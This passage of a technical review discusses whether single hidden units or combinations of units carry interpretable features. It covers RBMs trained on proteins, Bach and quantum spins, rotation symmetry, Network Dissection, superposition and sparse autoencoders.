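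In this work, "broad" describes differences that account for much of the variation between images. In photographs and digits, these differences usually also cover a large area of the image. Olshausen and Field had found that the principal components of natural images spread across the whole patch, so an RBM's weights should look spread out early in training. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues needed long training to get edges from an ordinary RBM.

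The mode analysis does not explain how local features form afterwards. Bachtis and colleagues found that the match with principal components was temporary, as the RBM went on to learn better patterns, and they describe this as a limit of current theory. The best evidence for the later stage is Tubiana and Monasson's measurement of weights that became sparse during training. The two results are consistent, but they come from different networks. A mode also involves the whole hidden layer, so its growth does not show when any one unit became a stroke detector.

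### What depth gains when data consist of parts

The theories of the compositional regime and of training dynamics concern RBMs with one hidden layer. For the benefit of several layers, the clearest account comes from networks that learn with labels. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, invented a family of artificial tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its class label:

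1. The label produces a group of s high-level features, chosen from m equivalent groups.
2. Each of these features produces a group of s lower-level features, again chosen from m equivalent groups.
3. This continues for L levels in all, and the features at the bottom are the input.

A label such as "portrait" might produce a face and a background, and the face might then produce eyes and a mouth. The artificial features have no such meanings, because the rules are random. The m groups that one feature can produce are synonyms, since swapping one for another does not change the label.

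A deep network needed about n_c·mᴸ training examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. A network with one hidden layer needed a number proportional to the total number of inputs the rules can generate. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms, groups of two and three levels, the deep network would need about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, while the rules can generate 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, inputs.

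The deep networks succeeded by learning to ignore the choice of synonym. Once they had trained on enough examples, swapping synonyms in the input barely affected the activity from the second layer on. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks trained in a way that barely changed their features did as badly as shallow ones.

This supports the intuition behind the progression from edges to parts, but its implications for DBNs are limited in two ways. Cagnetta and colleagues found that learning succeeds when there are enough examples to detect correlations between low-level features and labels. A DBN has no labels in its unsupervised phase, so it would have to discover synonyms from how features occur together. Their measure of sensitivity to synonyms also compares the activity of a whole layer, so a layer could be completely insensitive to synonyms without any one unit representing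 "face".

### Setting units by hand to design proteins

Experiments on protein, music and spin data have tested single units more directly. Their RBMs have one hidden layer, so the experiments can show whether a unit is interpretable but not whether units become more abstract from one layer to the next.

A protein is a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acid. Related proteins in different species form a family, and biologists line up their sequences to compare matching positions, called sites. In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) trained RBMs on 20 families and described three natural ones in detail.

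| Family | Sequences | Sites | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunitz domain | 8,062 | 53 | 100 |
| WW domain | 7,503 | 31 | 100 |
| Hsp70 | 32,170 | 675 | 200 |

The visible units encoded amino acids instead of pixels. The hidden units could take positive and negative values, so each could represent two opposing patterns. A penalty kept the weights sparse, partly to make them easier to interpret.

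Some units matched known features of the proteins. In the Kunitz domain, which blocks protein-cutting enzymes such as trypsin, one unit had large weights at two sites that touch in the folded protein. Its input was strongly negative if the first site had a positive charge and the second a negative one, and positive if the charges were reversed. Another unit had its largest weights in the loop that binds to the enzyme. This unit's input was large and positive for Kunitz domains known to block trypsin, and negative or near zero for two that do not.

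Laboratory experiments by other groups support the second interpretation. Replacing an amino acid that the unit favours at site 12 destroyed one protein's ability to block the enzyme, and three changes in the loop enabled a protein that does not normally block trypsin to do so. Both results agree with the signs of the weights.

Other units reflected ancestry rather than structure or function. One Kunitz unit responded to a cluster of closely related sequences, most of them versions of the protein bikunin.

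Tubiana and colleagues chose the five Kunitz units they discuss partly for their large weights, sparse weights and agreement with the literature. Because the five were selected this way, they show that a unit can match a biological feature, but not what share of the 100 units do. The other 95 appear in the supplement, where Tubiana and colleagues found many more structural and ancestral features. Using the penalty to make the weights sparser also made the RBM less accurate at predicting which sites touch.

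In the WW domain, two units together separated the types of molecule that the protein binds. Tubiana and colleagues then ran the network downward, holding these two units at chosen values and leaving the others free.

| Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Natural sequences | Sequences designed by setting the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Type I | Fall in the type I cluster |
| Positive | Positive | Types II and III | Fall in the type II/III cluster |
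| Positive | Negative | Type IV | Fall in the type IV cluster |
| Strongly negative | Negative | None | A new cluster whose binding is unknown |

Types II and III have positive values on both units, but type IV is also positive on unit 3 and type I on unit 4, so neither unit alone identifies types II and III. The units represent two properties of the protein, the shape of a binding pocket and the length of a loop, and each binding type is a combination of these. A search for a "type II unit" would therefore have failed, even though the two units together distinguish types II and III from the others.

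Tubiana and colleagues made a similar hybrid for the Kunitz domain by combining the bikunin pattern with the loss of a chemical bridge, two features that never occur together in nature. The designed sequences differed a lot from all natural ones but were about as probable under the RBM. This is weak evidence that they would work, since the same RBM had generated them. They also scored well under a simpler model trained on the same data.

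di Sarra and colleagues report that later laboratory tests found working proteins among sequences generated by RBMs. They write that the use of hidden units to steer designs towards a chosen function "remains to be fully explored". Their review also describes RBMs trained in the compositional regime on the brain activity of zebrafish larvae, which found about 200 groups of neurons, each confined to one part of the brain.

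### Switching on one unit at a time in an RBM trained on Bach

Music might consist of chords and short phrases, much as digits consist of strokes. In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) looked for units that represent these parts. They converted 56 pieces by J. S. Bach into black-and-white images, with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical axis. Each image covered two bars and had 72×192 pixels. With 12 transpositions (versions shifted up or down in pitch), they had 21,444 images to train an RBM with 2,048 binary hidden units.

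They then switched on each hidden unit alone and calculated how this changed the probability of every pixel:

Δᵢ = σ(bᵢ + wᵢⱼ) − σ(bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the bias of pixel i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between that pixel and the chosen unit. The resulting pictures showed local textures of pitch and timing, often about as long as a sixteenth note. Kobayashi and Watanabe could not identify chords in any of them and saw hardly any typical melodic phrases.

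The network still generated music with several chords, including E major and B major triads, and Kobayashi and Watanabe suggest that combinations of units may hold this information. The generation method helped, however. Ordinary sampling produced noise or a few sparse lines, so they used a rule that repeatedly switched on the most probable pixels.

Switching on one unit alone is likely to miss notes that depend on several units. Only about 4% of the pixels in the training images are on, so most pixels need a strongly negative bias. If a pixel has a bias of −6, one unit with a weight of 3 raises its probability of being on from 0.002 to 0.047, a change too small to stand out in that unit's picture. Three such units together raise it to 0.95.

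The training method may also have contributed, since Kobayashi and Watanabe used contrastive divergence without a sparsity penalty, unlike the protein study. They also cite a conflicting earlier result, in which Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues found recognisable harmonies in pictures from an RBM trained on music. The absence of chord units in one network is therefore not strong evidence that RBMs cannot learn them.

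The hidden layer also did not represent a transposed piece as the same music. Kobayashi and Watanabe compared hidden patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction. One piece had an average similarity of 0.231 to its own version a semitone higher or lower, but 0.245 to the transposed version of a different piece. The similarities between the input images followed the same order, so the hidden layer mostly reflected which notes overlapped. A convolutional RBM that shared its filters across pitches could detect the same chord at any pitch.

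### Removing units from models of quantum spin rings

Besides switching a unit on to see what it can produce, researchers can remove it to see what the network loses. In *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026) removed units from RBMs that describe rings of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins in these rings tend to point in opposite directions, so the magnetic order is an alternating pattern.

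The RBM gives each arrangement of the N spins an amplitude, whose square is proportional to the arrangement's probability:

ψ(σ) = exp(Σᵢ aᵢσᵢ) Πⱼ 2cosh(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢσᵢ)

Each spin σᵢ is +1 or −1, and each hidden unit contributes one factor to the product. Removing a unit removes its factor. Training searches for the amplitudes with the lowest physical energy and uses no dataset, so these units, unlike those in a DBN, do not learn features from examples.

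In principle, a single unit could produce the alternating pattern. With four spins, weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and no biases, one unit makes each of the two perfectly alternating arrangements about 14 times as probable as the arrangement with all spins up. In a trained RBM with four spins and eight hidden units, two units had clearly alternating weights. When Mummaneni and Sajjan removed one of them, unit 3, the energy changed by more than 50% and the alternating pattern disappeared. But neither unit could reproduce the pattern when it was the only one they kept.

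With eight spins and 16 hidden units, no single unit dominated. Removing one of the more influential units often reversed the pattern, so spins that should have pointed up tended to point down.

Mummaneni and Sajjan then trained 280 RBMs on rings of 8 to 20 spins, with two to five hidden units per spin, and analysed the 279 that came close enough to the correct energy. They called a unit important if removing it changed the energy or the correlations between spins by more than 30%. The number of important units grew roughly as N^0.4, where N is the number of spins. With a fixed number of hidden units per spin, doubling the size of the ring would double the total number of hidden units but give only about 1.3 times as many important ones.

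The 30% threshold is arbitrary, and at 10% nearly all units count as important. The slower-than-proportional growth held for thresholds from about 15% to 35%, but the fits were moderate, explaining between 47% and 78% of the variation.

If the important units alone carried the order, a network with only those units should work almost as well as the full one. Mummaneni and Sajjan tested this at four ring sizes.

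| Spins in the ring | Energy error with only the important units |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 114% |

For each size, the table shows the number of hidden units per spin that gave the smallest error. The important units still reproduced the alternating shape of the correlations, while the remaining units gave flat or reversed correlations. Removing units one at a time therefore found units that matter for the order but missed contributions that several units make together. If two units have nearly the same weights, removing either one may have little effect, so both can count as unimportant even if removing them together would destroy the pattern. Removing units in groups, as Prince and colleagues did with face units, could reveal such cases.

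## Whether single units or combinations of units carry the features

Interpreting a network unit by unit, like removing units one at a time, can miss what several units do together. It assumes that the individual units are a better set of axes for describing a layer's activity than any other set. A layer with n hidden units turns an image x into a list of n numbers, φ(x), which is a point in an n-dimensional space. The value of unit i is the point's position along the i-th axis. One can also measure its position along any other direction v:

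φ(x)·v = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x)

A single unit is a direction in which one vᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0. If a layer has two units, A and B, then A + B and A − B are also directions, and together they contain the same information as A and B. A layer could therefore have a direction that detects faces without having a single unit that does.

### Top images for random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Erhan and Goodfellow, challenged this assumption. They first displayed the images that gave individual units their highest values. They then chose random directions v and displayed the images with the highest φ(x)·v. They did this for a convolutional network trained to classify MNIST digits and for AlexNet, using images not used in training.

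The images with the highest activation along a random direction seemed as closely related to each other as those for a single unit. On digits, the images for one unit shared a round stroke in the lower half, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

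The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and the digit figures show only four units and four directions. Both networks in this comparison were trained with labels. The paper also covers a digit autoencoder and the YouTube network with the face unit, but only in a separate experiment on tiny image changes that make a classifier fail.

Top images can also look alike largely regardless of the choice of axes. Suppose a network places the images of each digit in a tight cluster. Along most directions, one cluster will lie further out than the others. If the 2s have values around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all other digits have values around 2 or lower, almost all of the top ten images will be 2s. In one of the printed rows for a random direction, nearly every image is a 2. The test shows that the network groups similar images, but it can't show whether the units separate those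 groups better than other directions do. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that looking at top images does not explain how the network treats the rest of the inputs.

### A hidden layer that can rotate freely

For one kind of RBM, there is a proof that single units have no fixed meaning. Its hidden units have no biases and take any real value, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. With pixels of 0 or 1, the energy is:

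E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ²/2 − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Let Iⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ be the input to hidden unit j. To find the probability of an image, one integrates over every value the hidden units could take. Each unit contributes:

∫ e^(−h²/2 + hIⱼ) dh = √(2π) e^(Iⱼ²/2)

Multiplying these factors together gives:

p(v) ∝ exp(aᵀv + ½ Σⱼ Iⱼ²) = exp(aᵀv + ½ vᵀWWᵀv)

The matrix W has a row for each pixel and a column for each hidden unit, so each column is one unit's filter. The weights affect the probability only through WWᵀ. If R is a rotation, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and therefore:

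(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The columns of WR are mixtures of the original filters and can look entirely different, but the model assigns every image the same probability as before. Training the model to make the training images more probable therefore doesn't favor either set of filters.

*Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (Decelle and Furtlehner, 2020) derives this result. *On the mapping between Hopfield networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Smart and Zilman, 2021) reaches the same formula through Hopfield networks, an older type of network that stores patterns, and notes that many different RBMs correspond to one Hopfield network. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2019) concludes that the weights of different hidden units cannot be interpreted separately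 in this case.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows the effect. At first, one unit has a weight of 2 to the left pixel and the other has a weight of 2 to the right pixel, so each detects a spot. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives one unit a weight of √2 to both pixels, and the other a weight of −√2 to the left pixel and √2 to the right. The first unit now detects overall brightness, and the second detects an edge from dark on the left to light on the right.

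The table gives the probability of each image relative to an image with both pixels dark. All biases are zero.

| Image | Gaussian units, either pair | Binary spot detectors | Binary brightness and edge detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left bright | 7.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Right bright | 7.4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Both bright | 54.6 | 17.6 | 9.0 |

With Gaussian units, the two pairs are equivalent, so there is no answer to whether this network detects spots or edges.

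Decelle and Furtlehner describe an experiment in which this freedom affected what an RBM learned. Researchers generated artificial data from known patterns and used the data to train an RBM with Gaussian hidden units. Its weights covered the right subspace, but the individual filters overlapped only weakly with the true patterns.

### How binary units and penalties fix the axes

The hidden units of a standard DBN are binary, so each one contributes a sum over its two states, 1 + e^(Iⱼ), instead of an integral. The product of these sums depends on more than WWᵀ, so the last two columns of the table differ. If bright left and bright right pixels are equally common in the data, the spot detectors fit better than the rotated pair, because the rotated pair makes a bright right pixel four times as probable as a bright left one.

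Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) derived the equivalent result for other networks in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They calculated which linear mixtures of a layer's inputs can be undone by another linear mixture in a later layer.

| Units | Mixtures that a later layer can undo |
|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible mixture |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
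| Logistic | Reordering the units |

One can also swap the on and off states of a logistic unit by adjusting the weights and biases. None of these changes mixes two units, so rotating a layer of logistic units generally changes what the same kind of next layer can compute from it.

Binary hidden units can recover the separate causes behind an image. Decelle and Furtlehner describe a proof that an RBM with real-valued visible units and binary hidden units can act like independent component analysis, the method Bell and Sejnowski used to learn edge filters. The proof assumes independent sources, equal numbers of visible and hidden units, and visible noise that is small compared with the average signal. Under these conditions, training has a stable solution in which the weights separate the sources, but it is not guaranteed to reach that solution.

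A sparsity penalty can fix the axes even when the units are linear. The absolute values of the weights add up to 4 for the spot detectors and 5.7 for the rotated pair, so a penalty on this sum favours the spot detectors. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 8 for both pairs, so it favours neither. Penalising activity can also favour the spot detectors, because an image with one bright pixel gives them inputs of 2 and 0, but gives both rotated units inputs of about 1.4 in magnitude.

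The rotation argument therefore does not apply to the sparse binary networks of Lee and colleagues. But a network's preferred axes may not match anything people would recognise, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### Counting matches with human concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They combined several datasets into a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. In this study a "unit" is a group of hidden units that share a filter, and the method scores each one as follows:

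1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's map of activations for each.
2. Choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area where the marks and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers.
5. Assign the unit the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

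The cutoff is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since it gives 8/192, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the different concepts that had at least one matching unit.

One study tested which concepts matched single units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of scene. It then rotated the activity of the layer's 256 units at random and scored the 256 new directions in the same way. The number of concepts with a match fell by 80%, and it fell less when the rotation was smaller.

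The rotation removed no information, because a network that first reverses it gives exactly the same answers as the original. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn from rotated activity. They retrained the layers above the rotation and reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% without it. They repeated the concept count ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

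This result conflicts with the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, most likely because the two tests use different images. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images all seem to be of heads, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. A unit or direction can have many misses and false alarms that don't show up in its top few images, as the butterfly unit in AlexNet did.

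Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence, but their test compares units only with random directions. Some carefully chosen set of directions might match more concepts than the units do. The test also misses any feature outside its 1,197 concepts.

The rotated networks were all trained with labels, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a DBN. Zhou and colleagues also counted concepts in 12 networks trained without human labels, for example by colouring grey photographs or putting shuffled pieces of an image in order. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. If the units of a convolutional DBN were similar, there would be fewer object detectors for a rotation to destroy.

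Godfrey and colleagues rotated the output of one layer in a ResNet-50, another object-recognition network, and the number of interpretable units fell. When they trained a version without the ReLU at that point, rotation no longer reduced the number. In a third network, also without an activation function there, rotation increased the number. This fits the argument that the activation function makes individual units special. But the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so rotation could not reduce the number by as much.

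Even with ReLUs, combinations of units carry some of the features. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with the same design but different starting weights. When they could only reorder and rescale the units at the join, accuracy fell noticeably, though by less than 10% at all but one layer. When they could use any linear mixture of the units, they nearly recovered the original accuracy. The two networks had learned similar information but had divided it among their units differently.

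### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit that passes a concept test may also respond to other things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method of Bau and colleagues to describe units with combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". They started from single concepts, added others with "and", "or" and "not", and kept the combinations of up to ten concepts that best matched where the unit was active.

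For one unit in a scene-recognition network, the best single concept was "bullring", which passed the usual cutoff with a score of 0.05. A description with ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that this label was wrong, because the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Mu and Andreas inspected the descriptions of 128 units chosen at random from 512. They judged that 69% of the 128 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic.

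The boundary depends on what the judges recognise as related. The description of one unit included cradles, buses and fire escapes, which seem unrelated until one notices their vertical rails. Mu and Andreas counted this unit as meaningful, but a less observant judge might not have. The ten-concept descriptions also left much of the units' activity unexplained, with an average score of 0.099, so some units may have further meanings that the search did not find.

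Several units can also respond to the same thing. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) used activation maximisation to make an image for one unit, then checked how strongly the rest of its layer responded. Many other units often responded more strongly than the intended one. In a similar test by Erhan's group, units mostly responded best to their own patterns, but only after rescaling. Chen and colleagues compared the activations directly, so scale could explain some of the difference between the two results.

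### Fitting more features than units into a layer

Units may be polysemantic because a layer's features lie along directions that do not line up with its units. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, notes that the architecture sets the axes while training sets the feature directions, so the two need not match. If a layer had no more features than units, a rotation or other linear mixture could still give each feature its own axis.

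Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a harder case, in which a network has more features than units. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A network can use these directions for its features if it tolerates some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

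They showed it in a small network that had to pass five artificial features through a two-dimensional layer and then reconstruct them with ReLUs. The features differed in importance. What the network learned depended on how often each feature was absent:

- When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions.
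- At 90%, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

In the pentagon example of superposition, suppose the five feature directions are 72 degrees apart and each feature's reading is how far the layer's activity extends along its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two are negative. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1 above zero.

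| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both active, the result looks like a weak version of feature 2, even though feature 2 is absent. Such errors are rare only if features seldom occur together. If each of five features is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active for about 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this rises to 81%.

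Now suppose the two dimensions are hidden units, with the first aligned with feature 1. This unit has a value of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5, so it responds to three features. Rotating the axes can't fix this, because there are only two axes for five features.

Activation functions therefore encourage features to line up with units, while superposition makes this impossible for at least some features. Elhage and colleagues found both single-meaning and polysemantic units in their small networks, and wrote that it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

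Combinations of units can also represent something without superposition. In the protein RBM and in the compositional regime, several units work together but each still has its own meaning. One can interpret each unit separately and then combine the interpretations, which does not work for the units in the pentagon.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on a network's activations

If features lie along unknown directions, researchers have to find those directions before interpreting them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes searching for them with methods such as principal component analysis, sparse coding or K-means, then scoring how interpretable each direction is.

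Sparse autoencoders have become a common tool for this search. The procedure starts with a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. One runs many inputs through it, records the activity φ of one layer for each, and trains an autoencoder on the recordings. A typical design is:

f = ReLU(Eφ + b)

φ̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to minimise:

‖φ − φ̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

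As in earlier sparse autoencoders, the second term keeps most of the hidden units at zero. Column k of D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature, and fₖ is how strongly that feature is present. Together the columns are called a dictionary, which usually has many more columns than the layer has units. For the pentagon, a dictionary with five columns could in principle recover all five directions from the activity of two units.

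The newer autoencoders are mathematically close to the sparse autoencoders of 2007–2012 and to the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, but they are used to examine an existing network. The earlier autoencoders learned from images or from the layer below, and their hidden units became the network's own features. The newer ones can be removed without changing the original network, and their hidden units correspond to directions in that network rather than to single units.

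Much of this work has been on language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work that used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of two such models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, into concepts that people can interpret. Pach and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and reported in 2025 that the autoencoders learn features with a single meaning.

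A readable feature is not necessarily one that the network uses, and the dictionary's size can affect which features appear. Suppose a layer represents "red" and "round" along two directions at right angles, and both features have a value of 1 for a picture of a tomato. A dictionary with one column for each feature has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. With a third column halfway between the two directions, it can represent the tomato with a single value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.4λ. If red things are often round, training would favour this extra column, and the dictionary would contain a "red and round" feature even though the network represents the two properties separately.

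The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose reported in their 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If a feature appears in one run but not in another, it is hard to argue that it is one of the network's basic components. It may still be a useful description, just as both pairs of detectors are valid descriptions of the Gaussian RBM with two pixels. The penalty rules out free rotation but does not guarantee that every run finds the same solution.

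A dictionary also assumes that each feature is a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape. The angle of an edge, for example, returns to its starting point as the edge turns, so a circle would represent it more naturally than a line. A sparse autoencoder might cover the circle with several features, and how many would depend on the size of the dictionary.

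Finally, readable directions might come from the images rather than from anything the network has learned. Suppose each image patch is a sum of a few edges, as in sparse coding:

x = Σₖ aₖbₖ

Here bₖ is an edge and aₖ is its strength. An untrained linear layer with random weights M turns the patch into:

Mx = Σₖ aₖ(Mbₖ)

The strengths are unchanged, and most are still zero. A sparse autoencoder trained on this layer could therefore find the directions Mbₖ and produce one readable feature for each edge, even though the layer has learned nothing. A ReLU after the layer would distort the sum but would not necessarily destroy this structure.

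Untrained networks have passed some tests for units that respond to number or faces, so a high interpretability score for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should also be checked against an untrained network. One can train a second sparse autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. If they are similar, the high score is little evidence of what the network learned.
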